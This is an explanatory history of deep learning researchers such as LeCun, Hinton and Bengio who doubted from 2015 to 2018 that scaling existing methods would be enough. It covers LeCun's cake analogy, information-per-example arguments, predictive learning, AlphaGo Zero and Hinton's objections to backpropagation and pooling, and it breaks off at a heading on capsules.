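# Deep learning researchers who doubted that scale alone was enough, 2015 to 2018

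## What deep learning could do in 2015, and what doubting scale meant

Deep learning is a way of building software that learns from examples by passing data through many layers of simple calculations. It became the dominant method in artificial intelligence in the years after 2012, in good part because it kept improving as researchers increased its scale, which usually means the size of a model, the amount of training data and the computation used in training.

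Between 2015 and 2018, several of the people who had built deep learning said that enlarging existing methods, without important new ideas, would not be enough for human-level intelligence. The claim they doubted is called "scale alone" here. None of them disputed the much weaker claim that bigger networks work better. They included Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and taught at New York University; Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google; Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal; and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the head of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on deep learning.

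### How a network learns

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on a simple function of the total, z. In 2015 the usual function was f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and training changes their values. Large networks of the time had hundreds of millions of parameters.

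Backpropagation works out how each weight in a network should change to reduce the output's error, E. It starts at the output, where E comes from a comparison with the right answer, and works back towards the input. If a weight w carries the output y of one unit into the total z of the next, the chain rule of calculus gives ∂E/∂w = y · ∂E/∂z, which means that the effect of w on the error is y times the effect of z. The same rule passes these effects from each layer to the one below, so a single backward pass covers the whole network. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E, and repeats the cycle over many small batches of examples.

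The source of the error depends on the kind of learning. In supervised learning, people have labeled each example with the right answer, such as "car" or "chair" for a picture. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives rewards, but nobody tells it which action was right. Unsupervised learning uses no human labels. Its most important form, which researchers later called self-supervised learning, is predicting hidden parts of the data from the visible parts. For example, a system can learn to predict the next word of a sentence, because the text itself supplies the answer.

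An inductive bias, or prior, is an assumption built into a learning system that makes it more likely to learn some solutions than others. The standard example is the convolutional network, which LeCun developed in the late 1980s for reading handwriting. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. Units at different positions share the same weights, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image may also appear in another. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring responses, typically by keeping the strongest, so that a small shift of the image has little effect on the result.

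Attention lets a network weigh which of its inputs or internal vectors to use at each step. Bengio's group introduced it in 2014 for machine translation. Their system read the source sentence with recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one word at a time and keep a running summary. For each word of the translation, the system weighted every position in the source sentence and used the weighted sum. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which is used in large language models and replaces the recurrent networks with a design made up largely of attention layers.

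### What worked, and what it ran on

Deep learning advanced first in speech recognition, and by 2012 Android phones were using neural networks to transcribe speech. Image recognition followed that same year, with progress that can be measured by the results of an annual contest. The contest used pictures from ImageNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as a collection of over 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 categories, labeled by hand through crowdsourcing. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these pictures, in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among a program's top five guesses. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy et al., 2014) lists the winners' error rates: 15.3% in 2012, 11.2% in 2013, and 6.67% in 2014 for the network it introduced.

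People did not do much better. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) put human error at 5.1%, based on an annotator who had practised on the categories. Another annotator, tested on a smaller sample, got 12.0% wrong. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human estimate. The paper added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. One reason for the caution is that people made some of their errors because they didn't know a category existed or couldn't tell apart the contest's 120 kinds of dog.

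Labelled data and graphics processors (GPUs) made this possible. GPUs were made for video games, but they also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the winning network of 2012 on two GPUs in five to six days. They wrote that its size was limited by memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and that the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". One of the three is among the doubters covered in this report.

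### The joint forecast of May 2015

In May 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in the journal *Nature*. It is the best single statement of what they agreed on, and they were much more optimistic about scale in it than its reputation as a call for new ideas might suggest. Near the beginning they predicted that deep learning would have many more successes soon, because it needs little engineering by hand and so can easily take advantage of growth in computation and data.

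In the closing section, the three wrote that unsupervised learning had done much to revive interest in the field but had since been overshadowed by supervised learning. Around 2006 their groups had found that deep networks trained well if each layer first learned, without labels, to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. Once large labelled data sets became available, this step proved necessary only for small ones. The three nevertheless expected unsupervised learning "to become far more important in the longer term", because people and animals discover most of the structure of the world by observing it, without being told the name of every object.

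They also predicted that vision systems would use reinforcement learning to decide where to look, much as people move the small, sharp centre of their vision around a scene. They expected language systems to improve when recurrent networks learned to attend to one part of a text at a time. More generally, they expected major progress to come from systems that combine representation learning, the discovery of useful features in raw data, with complex reasoning. They wrote that "new paradigms are needed" to replace the rule-based handling of symbols with operations on large vectors.

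The three wanted to replace the rules used by the older, logic-based school of AI, so that sentence was not a concession to it. They thought the success of neural translation already cast serious doubt on the idea that understanding a sentence requires anything like internal symbolic expressions. They also thought the systems of 2015 lacked reasoning, and that it should come from neural networks of a kind not yet found.

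### Four different doubts

"Scale is not enough" can mean at least four things, and later events bear on them quite differently.

One doubt was that the training signal was wrong. This was above all LeCun's position, and he later compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the bulk of it. He explained his reasoning in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum* early in 2015. A baby learns without labels that the world has three dimensions and that an object still exists when another one hides it. Supervised systems learned nothing in this way and needed millions of labelled examples, so he thought they were missing basic principles of biological learning. But he also conceded that although unsupervised techniques now worked, "you can beat them by just collecting more data" and using supervised learning. Ananda (2015) quoted this back to him in an open letter in *Small Data requires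 Specialized Deep Learning and Yann LeCun response*. LeCun said this was why industry used only supervised learning, though he did not expect that to last.

Ananda replied that this left out fields such as medical imaging, where there are no billions of pictures to collect. More broadly, people have to produce the labels, so a method that depends on them cannot grow as fast as the supply of raw data. The doubt about the training signal can therefore be read as partly a doubt about how far supervised learning could scale, and solving the problem would make scale more useful.

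A second possibility is that the architecture is wrong, and Hinton was the main proponent of this view. He objected to pooling, the step that lets a convolutional network ignore small shifts, because it throws away information about where things are. A bigger network of the same design throws away that information too. In a public question-and-answer session at the end of 2014, reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), he called pooling "a big mistake" and the fact that it works so well "a disaster". His alternative was the capsule, a group of neurons that represents an object's pose as well as its presence.

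Hinton also held the doubt about the learning algorithm, which is more fundamental because nearly every network of the period used backpropagation, whatever its design. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) quotes him as saying that he "now" thought "there is a small chance that the cortex really is doing backpropagation", so he seems to have been warming to the idea a little. Brains may well learn by some other procedure, but that alone wouldn't show that computers have to.

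Finally, the system may lack whole faculties, such as memory, planning or deliberate reasoning. Bengio and Hassabis were the main researchers who held this doubt. Bengio was interested in step-by-step reasoning, and Hassabis had a list of abilities that neuroscientists study in animals and people. In some early work, groups at Facebook and DeepMind had given neural networks a memory that they could learn to read from and write to. These systems could follow a very short story in which people walk between rooms and pick things up, then answer where someone or something had ended up. Bengio called these toy problems. This fourth doubt depends on whether engineers must design a faculty into a system or a large enough network will acquire it while learning something else, and in 2015 nobody had a network large enough to find out.

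### What the doubters granted

Bengio was the most explicit about size. In a talk at an IBM colloquium announced for 13 October 2015 in San Francisco (Chinkonsung, 2015, *Third Annual IBM Research Cognitive Colloquium*), he said that the bigger the models researchers trained, the better they were. He credited the slogan "bigger is better" to Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, who had worked on the 2012 ImageNet network. Bengio explained that current networks underfit, meaning they were too small, or trained too briefly, to absorb all the information in their data, so adding capacity was almost sure to help. He estimated that the largest networks were between a bee and a frog in size. But he also said he believed there were obstacles and that bigger was "not going to be enough". Besides computation, the challenges he listed were language understanding, with the reasoning it requires, and learning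 without labels.

Bengio did not claim that any task was impossible for deep learning. When a panel chair asked that afternoon what it would be unable to do, he answered that "we don't know what's impossible", according to IBM's *Live Blogging from the Cognitive Colloquium*. Brains can do these tasks, so methods for doing them exist.

LeCun also credited computing power, saying in May 2014 that the big advance in computer vision came from the arrival of GPUs that could perform over a trillion operations a second (quoted in the collection *Yann LeCun*). He was more sceptical about extrapolation. In the *Spectrum* interview, excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* (2015), he said that the first part of an S-shaped curve looks a lot like an exponential, and that progress of that kind very likely runs into some physical, economic or social limit. KDnuggets reported that Hinton,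 asked to weigh big new ideas against computing power, preferred not to choose. The evidence that Hassabis valued computing power is more indirect. DeepMind's best-known system of early 2015 was a deep network that learned to play dozens of video games from the screen and the score, over very long training runs.

### The case for computation

The best-known statement of the opposing view came slightly later, in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which looked back over seventy years of AI research. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, based his argument on the falling price of computation. Available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers get better results by building in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period computing power grows enormously, and simpler methods that can make use of it win. In 1997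 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with search and learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and then deep learning, with less human knowledge and more computation, beat earlier statistical methods. Sutton concluded that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, but that its benefits then level off and it even hinders progress. He argued that minds are too complicated for anyone to write down their contents, so researchers should build in only the general methods that can find such complexity for themselves.

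Scaling also had quantitative support. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured how error falls as training data grows and found that it follows a power law in every domain tested. The law is ε(m) ∝ α·m^β, where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the problem and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply the error falls. A power law has no point at which more data stops helping, and a laboratory that knows its exponent can work out in advance how much more data an improvement will need. This is a strong argument for spending a research budget on more data and larger models, because the return can be calculated, while a new architecture may or may not work.

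The same formula shows how much more data a given improvement requires. Theoretical work had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, but researchers had to find the real ones by experiment. At −0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data; at −0.1, it would take about a thousand times as much. A smooth curve also describes only the error on the task being measured, and the doubters were asking whether a low enough error on some task amounts to reasoning.

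In his essay, Sutton called for general methods that use computation well, not for scale alone, and a new one would be welcome. His argument is therefore strongest against proposals that build in a theory of how objects or thoughts are structured, such as capsules, and against designs with a separate part for each mental faculty. It hardly applies to LeCun's demand for a different training signal, because learning by prediction from unlabelled data is about as general as a method can be and can use a great deal of computation.

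### Why the period ends in February 2019

On 14 February 2019 the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called it a "direct scale-up" of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. It could produce rudimentary translations, summaries and answers to questions without being trained for those tasks. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the use of common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

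It was not a strong system by later standards. It translated and summarised far worse than specialised programs did, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But until then the argument about scale had mostly concerned networks that did one job, where increasing the size reduced the error. This larger network had begun to do several jobs that nobody had trained it for. According to the fourth doubt, that sort of ability would need new machinery.

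GPT-2 does not settle the matter in favour of size, because it already included two of the changes that the doubters had wanted. It learned by prediction, without labels, as LeCun had urged, and its architecture grew out of the attention mechanism from Bengio's laboratory. Bengio had also published a neural network for its task, predicting the next word, in 2000. LeCun had been looking for the breakthrough in video, and he said in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, that he had not expected this kind of learning to succeed mainly in language. GPT-2 was still trained by backpropagation, the part that Hinton most distrusted. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton next set out their views together in their Turing lecture of 2021, when they had results of this kind to answer. OpenAI, meanwhile, expected performance to rise further with more computation and data.

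## Yann LeCun: learning by prediction as the bulk of intelligence

LeCun's doubt about scale alone was about the training signal, and for years he illustrated it with a picture of a cake. The picture was partly a joke, but it was based on an argument about quantities of information that was also a reason to use larger networks.

### The cake and its versions

The best-known version of LeCun's argument dates from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. A post on the technology site Slashdot concluded that true AI no longer needed any big breakthroughs. LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong" in a reply reprinted in Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*. "If intelligence was a cake," he wrote, "unsupervised learning would be the cake", with supervised learning as the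 icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. AlphaGo had only the icing and the cherry, since it had learned first from recorded human games and then from the results of games against itself. LeCun added that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake, and that this was only the obstacle they knew about.

LeCun introduced the cake comparison with the words "As I've said in previous statements". He had used it at least once before, in his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France on 4 February 2016, five weeks before the match. The slides, *L'apprentissage Profond* (LeCun, 2016), show the three kinds of learning as cherry, icing and cake. He may have used it even earlier. In a talk at Brown University, announced for 27 November 2017 (NESS, 2017), he recalled that he first showed the slide at DeepMind, "the temple of reinforcement learning", and had meant it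 to be a little obnoxious, but he did not date that visit. He had already expressed the underlying view in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum* in early 2015.

LeCun was using the cake analogy by February 2016, at least ten months before the December 2016 date given in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). In December he gave a keynote at NIPS, the main annual conference on neural networks, and the analogy spread through the field. The keynote's abstract, NIPS's *Predictive Learning*, doesn't mention the cake. In it, LeCun argued that machines must learn predictive models of the world from raw images, video and text, and that reinforcement learning also needs such models to plan ahead.

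LeCun made small changes to his cake analogy over time. In January 2017, in *A Path to AI*, he made the cake a *génoise* sponge. He also added a slide to assure people that he wasn't taking a jab at reinforcement learning, which his own laboratory had used to win a 2016 contest for programs that play the shooting game Doom.

LeCun made a larger change in February 2019, the month GPT-2 was announced, when he replaced the term "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" at a computer chip conference in San Francisco. The new term better described what he had meant all along, since the network does have correct answers to learn from. According to Synced, he told the audience that the future was "self-supervised learning with massive amounts of data and very large networks".

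### What there is to learn by watching

LeCun used studies of infants as evidence that people and animals learn mostly by observation. At Brown he described an experiment he had learned about from Emmanuel Dupoux, a cognitive scientist in Paris. An experimenter pushes a toy car off the edge of its support, and a hidden attachment keeps it in the air. Babies under six months show little surprise, but after eight months they stare. Psychologists time such stares to estimate when infants develop particular expectations about the world. Babies know at two or three months that a hidden object still exists, and they know about gravity and inertia at roughly six to eight months.

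LeCun concluded that babies learn these things by observation, since nobody teaches them and at that age they control their limbs too poorly to find out much by trial and error. The ages alone do not prove this, because an ability that appears at eight months could also have matured on an inborn schedule. LeCun treated how much inborn structure animals need as an open question.

His account of how prediction could teach such things is more persuasive. When a person's head moves to one side, near objects shift more than distant ones, and the simplest way to predict the new view is to represent how far away everything is. A network that learned to predict such views well would therefore have to represent depth in some form, even if its training data contained no depth labels. Similarly, a network that learned to continue a film of a falling object should have to represent gravity in some form.

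LeCun defined common sense as the ability to fill in blanks of this kind, in space, in time, or in a story. Someone who hears that Gérard picked up his bag and left the room knows, without being told, that Gérard stood up, that he probably used the door, and that the bag is gone too.

### Bits per example

LeCun's argument about information starts from the claim that the number of examples a large network needs depends on how much it has to predict. In the January 2017 slides he concluded, "The more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be."

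Training uses the information in the answers to set the network's weights, so a large network needs a huge number of examples if each answer contains little information. With more informative answers, the same number of examples can train a much larger network.

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. LeCun estimated that a reward, which comes only now and then, provides a few bits, a human label provides 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting future video frames provides millions of bits.

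The low figure for labels fits the ImageNet contest, where each label picks one of 1,000 categories and so contains log₂ 1000, or about 10, bits. The full training set, the best known of the period, has 1.28 million pictures, so its human-supplied labels total about 13 million bits. That is 1.6 megabytes, about the size of one photograph from a phone.

A reward provides even less information. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which is at most one bit. *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) reports that ELF OpenGo, a Go program from LeCun's laboratory, played 20 million games against itself on 2,000 GPUs over 14 days. The results of those games contain at most 20 million bits, not much more than the ImageNet labels.

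By comparison, a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, takes about 1.6 million bits. Eight such frames, or a third of a second of film, contain about as many bits as all the labels in ImageNet.

LeCun warned in 2017 that "these are unreliable bits", and a raw count does overstate what a network can learn from video. Most of a frame repeats the one before it, and some of the rest is unpredictable camera noise. But even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, six minutes of video would still supply as much information as the ImageNet labels.

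LeCun's argument is weaker where it moves from the amount of information in the labels to the size of the network. He told his audience at Brown that some networks trained on about a million ImageNet pictures had 100 million parameters and worked well, against everything in the statistics textbooks. The 13 million bits in the labels cannot fix 100 million weights one by one, so the amount of information in the labels is evidently not a strict limit on a network's size. He also granted that a network which has learned many kinds of object from labels can learn a new kind from very few examples, so it must have learned something more general than a list of names.

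LeCun's argument is best read as a claim about the content of what a network has to predict. A larger network can learn more only if that content includes more to learn, and the label "car" contains no information about what happens when a car drives off a cliff.

### Hinton's count

LeCun supported the argument with a calculation that Hinton had written out in his public question-and-answer session in 2014. LeCun added that Hinton had been making the same point since the late 1970s. The calculation, as reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, uses round figures of 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain and 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, in a lifetime. Synapses are the connections between nerve cells, and they act roughly like weights. To have one constraint for each synapse, the brain would need about 100,000 constraints per second of life. Hinton wrote that only perception, including the sense of where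 one's own limbs are, could supply that many.

Labels come nowhere near it. At 10 bits each, a child's parents would have to name 10,000 objects a second.

The calculation assumes that each synapse needs about one constraint of its own, and the ImageNet networks give some reason to doubt that. Genes might also supply some of the constraints, but they could not specify many synapses individually, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, far too few for 10¹⁴ connections. Even if the true requirement is a thousand times lower than Hinton's figure, it is still 100 constraints a second, and a child gets fewer than ten labels a second.

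In a 2020 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI godfather Geoff Hinton*, Hinton used the same count to call for larger networks. He compared the brain's 100 trillion synapses with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and said AI needed "a massive increase in scale" as well as quite a few conceptual breakthroughs.

### Why this was not an argument against size

In the Paris lecture, LeCun wrote that only unsupervised learning could provide enough information to train networks with billions of parameters, because labeling enough data would take too much work and learning from rewards would take too many trials. He evidently wanted such networks and was asking what would make them worth building. GPT-2, released three years later, was that large and learned by prediction, though from text.

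LeCun also expected learning by prediction to require at least 100 times the computing power of supervised learning, according to *Facebook's AI boss is on a mission to end spoon-fed machine intelligence*, The Register's report on a September 2016 talk.

LeCun denied that computing power would be enough by itself. In Paris he guessed that the brain was about a million times as powerful as a fast processor of the day, a gap that Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, would close in some 30 years, around 2045. Next to the date he wrote that "Compute power is not the whole story" and that researchers first had to understand the principles of learning. He listed four missing pieces of AI "besides computation": a theory of why deep networks work; a way to join deep learning to reasoning, planning and memory; a single method that would combine the three kinds of learning; and unsupervised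 learning that worked. Learning by prediction was his first priority, but he never presented it as sufficient. In *Obstacles to progress in AI* (LeCun, 2016), the summary of the September talk, he again asked for breakthroughs in reasoning, attention and memory as well.

### Why predicted video came out blurred

LeCun admitted in Paris that nobody knew how to do this kind of learning, "or even formulate it". The difficulty was that the world is only partly predictable, and networks trained in the usual way handle that badly.

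Suppose that a pen stands on its tip and someone lets go. It falls to the left half the time and to the right half the time, and nothing in the film so far indicates which. Take one pixel on the left that will be 1 if the pen lands there and 0 if it does not. The network must output a single number p for this pixel, and training penalises it by the square of its error. On average the penalty is

½(1 − p)² + ½(0 − p)².

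If the network predicts 1 or 0, it is right half the time and its average penalty is ½. The penalty is smallest at p = ½, where it is ¼. The same holds on the right-hand side, so the network with the lowest average penalty draws two half-transparent pens, one on each side. This picture is always wrong, but its average penalty is lower than that of a sharp picture that is right half the time.

For any uncertain quantity Y, the average squared error of a prediction p equals the variance of Y plus (p − the mean of Y)². The network can affect only the second term, which is zero when it predicts the mean. In a real film, thousands of details are uncertain at once, and the average of all the possible outcomes is a blurry image.

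This matters for the dispute over scale because using a larger network or more video does not remove the blur and only brings the output closer to the true average.

This problem is largely absent for text. A network that predicts the next word can give each word in its vocabulary a separate probability, so it can assign ½ to "left" and ½ to "right" without mixing them. The same method doesn't work for video because nobody can list all possible frames. By October 2019, LeCun judged that filling in blanks "works great" for language and "so-so" for images.

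### Adversarial networks and energy functions

In 2016 he favoured a remedy called adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. It trains two networks against each other. In LeCun's version for video, the generator takes the past frames X and random numbers Z and produces a possible future. The discriminator takes the past and a future and outputs a score. Training the discriminator lowers the score for futures that really followed and raises it for those the generator produced. Meanwhile, training the generator adjusts its weights to lower the scores of its outputs, using backpropagation through the discriminator to calculate the changes.

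In the example of the pen, two half-transparent pens never appear in real film, so the discriminator learns to give them a high score. It gives a low score to a solid pen on either the left or the right. The generator therefore has to produce one or the other, and Z determines which. According to *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (LeCun and Vodrahalli, 2017), a listener's notes on a lecture of November 2017, a prediction should not be penalized for differing from what happened if it belongs to the set of plausible futures.

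LeCun had tried this with Michael Mathieu and Camille Couprie. Their network took in four to eight frames of video and predicted the next one to eight, and adversarial training made the predictions sharper. In his slides of February 2016, January 2017 and October 2019, he reported some success but wrote that "we are far from a complete solution". In the heading of another slide in 2017, he called adversarial training "the key to predicting under uncertainty", but by October 2019 he had put a question mark after the phrase.

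He saw adversarial training as a case of energy-based learning, a more general approach. A network computes a number F(x, y), the energy, which should be low when y is a plausible continuation of x and high when it is not. To make a prediction, the system looks for a y with low energy. More than one y can have low energy. In the pen example, the energy may be low on the left and on the right but high between them, where the average lies.

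An energy can be turned into a probability:

P(y | x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / ∫ exp(−βF(x, y′)) dy′

Here β sets how sharply the probability falls as the energy rises. The integral runs over every possible y′, which for video means every possible clip, so no computer can calculate it. LeCun advised avoiding probabilities unless they were absolutely necessary. Without them, training needs another way to keep the energy of implausible futures high. Lowering the energy of real examples is easy, but choosing where to raise it is hard because there are vastly more implausible futures than anyone could show the network. The generator helps the discriminator do this by repeatedly finding implausible futures whose energy is still too low.

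By 2019 LeCun was giving more attention to another method, which adds a hidden variable z for whatever the past does not determine. For the pen, z would say "left" or "right". The system makes a sharp prediction for each value of z, and training counts only the error of the best one:

F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

E is the error for a given z. A network that draws a solid pen on the left for one value of z and on the right for the other now has no error, whichever way the pen falls. But if z could describe the entire next frame, the network could reproduce any future, likely or not, without learning anything about pens. LeCun therefore limited how much information z could hold, for example by adding noise to it.

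All these methods still tried to produce the future frame itself. By 2022, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning*, LeCun was suggesting that the field move away from such generative models in favour of models that predict an abstract description of the frame. This was a sizeable change from 2016, when he had correctly identified the obstacle but preferred a method that did not overcome it.

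### The agent that prediction was for

Prediction was a means to an end. In the January 2017 slides LeCun sketched a complete agent with five parts:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts what state will follow from a given action.
- **The actor** proposes actions.
- **The critic** predicts how costly the results will be in the long run.
- **The objective** measures how far the agent is from being "happy", and the agent acts to lower this cost.

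Before the agent acts, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts where they would lead, and the critic estimates the cost. The agent then adjusts the sequence to reduce the predicted cost. If every part is a smooth function, backpropagation can find these adjustments just as it finds changes to weights.

LeCun did not present planning with a model of the world as new. Engineers had planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using equations of motion that they wrote down themselves. In 1991 Rich Sutton, later the author of *The Bitter Lesson*, had proposed that a learning system should try out actions in an internal model of the world. The missing part was a way to learn the model from observation when nobody could write down the equations, and LeCun expected learning by prediction to provide it.

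He also divided the objective into two parts. One would be a fixed, built-in safeguard, which he compared to instinct, and the other would learn from human trainers what they value.

A small version of the design existed by 2019. LeCun and two colleagues, Mikael Henaff and Alfredo Canziani, used film from a camera above a highway to train a model to predict how the surrounding cars would move. A second network then learned to drive entirely inside this model, by using it to predict 20 steps ahead and reducing a score that rose when the car left its lane or came too close to another. Training also included a penalty for situations in which several versions of the model made different predictions, and LeCun noted that the method "doesn't work without it". Without the penalty, the driving network could drift into situations unlike those in the film, where the model's predictions of a low score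 were unreliable. The test placed a simulated car in recorded traffic, so the other drivers could not react to it.

LeCun considered this kind of planning a form of reasoning. Reasoning over stored facts also needs a working memory, and he doubted that one would emerge simply from making networks larger. When asked about this in the podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he answered "No, it's not clear". He said that networks with a separate memory might have had the right structure, but they did not quite work once the memory had to hold all of Wikipedia, so new ideas were necessary.

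### The objection from AlphaGo Zero

On 12 March 2016, the day AlphaGo clinched the match, LeCun congratulated DeepMind on Facebook and asked whether it could do the same "purely through reinforcement learning", without first training on human games. Netimperative's *Battle of the brains* (2016) quoted the post as one of several critical remarks about a rival.

In October 2017, 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. It was given only the rules of Go, started from random play, and became much stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. In December its successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. Neither system learned from human examples or by watching the world. They got that far with reinforcement learning alone, the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, so it was fair to ask how much they needed the predictive learning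 he called the cake.

LeCun responded between the two announcements. In *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?*, the summary of a lecture at MIT on 1 November, LeCun (2017) argued that reinforcement learning needs too many trials to be practical in the real world. At Brown later that month, he called AlphaGo Zero "pretty amazing" but listed what makes Go easy. A player chooses from a limited set of moves, sees the whole board, and gets a clear result, and a computer can play the game very fast. A car has none of these advantages. He estimated, half-jokingly, that a car learning from reward alone would have to run off a cliff 50,000 times before it learned that this was a bad idea, and would then need many more attempts to learn how to avoid it. Chess and shogi share these features with Go, so his argument also applies to AlphaZero.

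The way AlphaGo Zero learned also partly supports LeCun. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and its network learned to match the moves the search preferred as well as to predict the winner. It therefore got much more than one bit from each game. The extra information came from the search, which depended on the rules of Go, a perfect model of the game. Tian (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, pointed out that to apply the same search to an Atari video game, researchers would have to adopt a predictive model or build a simulator of the game into the training. AlphaGo Zero thus showed how well an agent can plan when it is given a world model, but left open LeCun's problem of how to get one.

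Researchers in reinforcement learning proposed another answer, which was to make rewards more informative. DeepMind responded to the slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, and Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed it at NIPS in 2017. His example was a technique called hindsight experience replay. If a robot tries to push an object to one place and it ends up in another, the program treats the second place as the goal and learns from the attempt as a success. The program therefore learns more from each trial. This approach is consistent with LeCun's view that rewards provided too little information.

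The number of trials remained very large. In his 2019 slides, LeCun cited a system that needed 18 million frames of Atari games, or 83 hours of play, to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes. The comparison is not quite fair as a test of learning methods, because a new player already knows what a ladder or a ball is. LeCun would have said that this supported his argument, since people get that knowledge mostly by watching.

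He did concede that reinforcement learning matters somewhat more than he had suggested. By the time of the Brown talk, he had changed the cake in his analogy to a Black Forest cake, which has cherries all the way through, and he told the audience that "the cherry is not optional".

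## Geoffrey Hinton: doubts about backpropagation, and capsule networks

LeCun wanted to change what a network learns to predict, but he kept backpropagation and the convolutional network, which he had invented. In the autumn of 2017, Hinton raised objections to both within weeks of each other. He doubted that backpropagation was the right way for a network to learn, and that a convolutional network was the right design for vision. The capsule networks he published that autumn addressed only the second objection, and he still trained them by backpropagation.

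### The Axios interview

On 13 September 2017 Hinton spoke to the news site Axios at an AI conference in Toronto. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), he was now "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and said, "My view is throw it all away and start again." He thought researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods to make much more progress. He also quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that science advances one funeral at a time, and said the future depended on some graduate student who was deeply suspicious of everything Hinton had said. Other scientists at the conference disagreed and said backpropagation still had a core role.

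The remark got attention because Hinton, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, had written the 1986 paper that made backpropagation famous. By 2017 the field had no serious alternative to it. MIT Technology Review quoted Jon Cohen, a computational psychologist at Princeton, who called backpropagation "what all of deep learning is based on—literally everything".

Hinton doubted backpropagation because he did not think the brain learns this way, and because he thought people clearly learn without so many labelled examples. WPI, an engineering university in Massachusetts, summarised his worry as doubt that backpropagation resembles the brain closely enough, or can advance the technology much further. The biological objection is old. Backpropagation sends the error backwards through the same connections that carried the signal forwards, with the same weights, and there is little evidence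 of such wiring in the cortex. In 2014 Hinton had acknowledged a small chance that the cortex uses backpropagation anyway.

Neither reason is very strong as an argument about machines. The complaint about labels is the same as LeCun's complaint about the training signal, which LeCun meant to fix while keeping backpropagation. Even if the biological point is right, computers do not have to work the way brains do. Hinton also had no replacement for backpropagation in 2017. His case against convolutional networks was much more developed.

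### An exponential bill for new viewpoints

Hinton had complained for years that pooling throws away information about where things are. In 2017 he and two colleagues at Google in Toronto added an argument about efficiency in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017). They looked for a weakness that might one day make convolutional networks obsolete, and suggested it was the difficulty these networks have with viewpoints absent from their training data.

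A convolutional network handles shifts well because it applies the same detector at every position, but it has no equivalent for rotation, size or skew. The designer can either copy each detector for every combination of these or train the network on labelled pictures of every combination. Either way, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ways an object can vary. Six numbers describe how a flat shape can move, turn, stretch and shear on a page, and two of them give its position. Covering ten settings for each of the other four takes 10,000 copies of each detector, and a fifth kind of variation raises that to 100,000.

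Sabour and her colleagues saw a precedent in speech recognition, where the best systems used hidden Markov models for thirty years. These models were easy to train on small computers and improved for decades, but they can be in only one state at a time. A hidden Markov model therefore needs about a million states to remember 20 bits about its recent output, and about a trillion to remember 40, whereas a recurrent network needs only twice as many neurons to remember twice as much. The researchers thought this inefficiency eventually made hidden Markov models obsolete.

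If the same is true of convolutional networks, scale alone fails in vision for a mathematical reason, because exponential growth eventually exceeds any budget. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a network must learn each combination separately. A network that had learned how objects in general look when they turn could apply that knowledge to an object it had seen from only one side. Sabour and colleagues wanted to build that ability in, but they did not show that an ordinary network could never learn it.

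### How capsules and routing work

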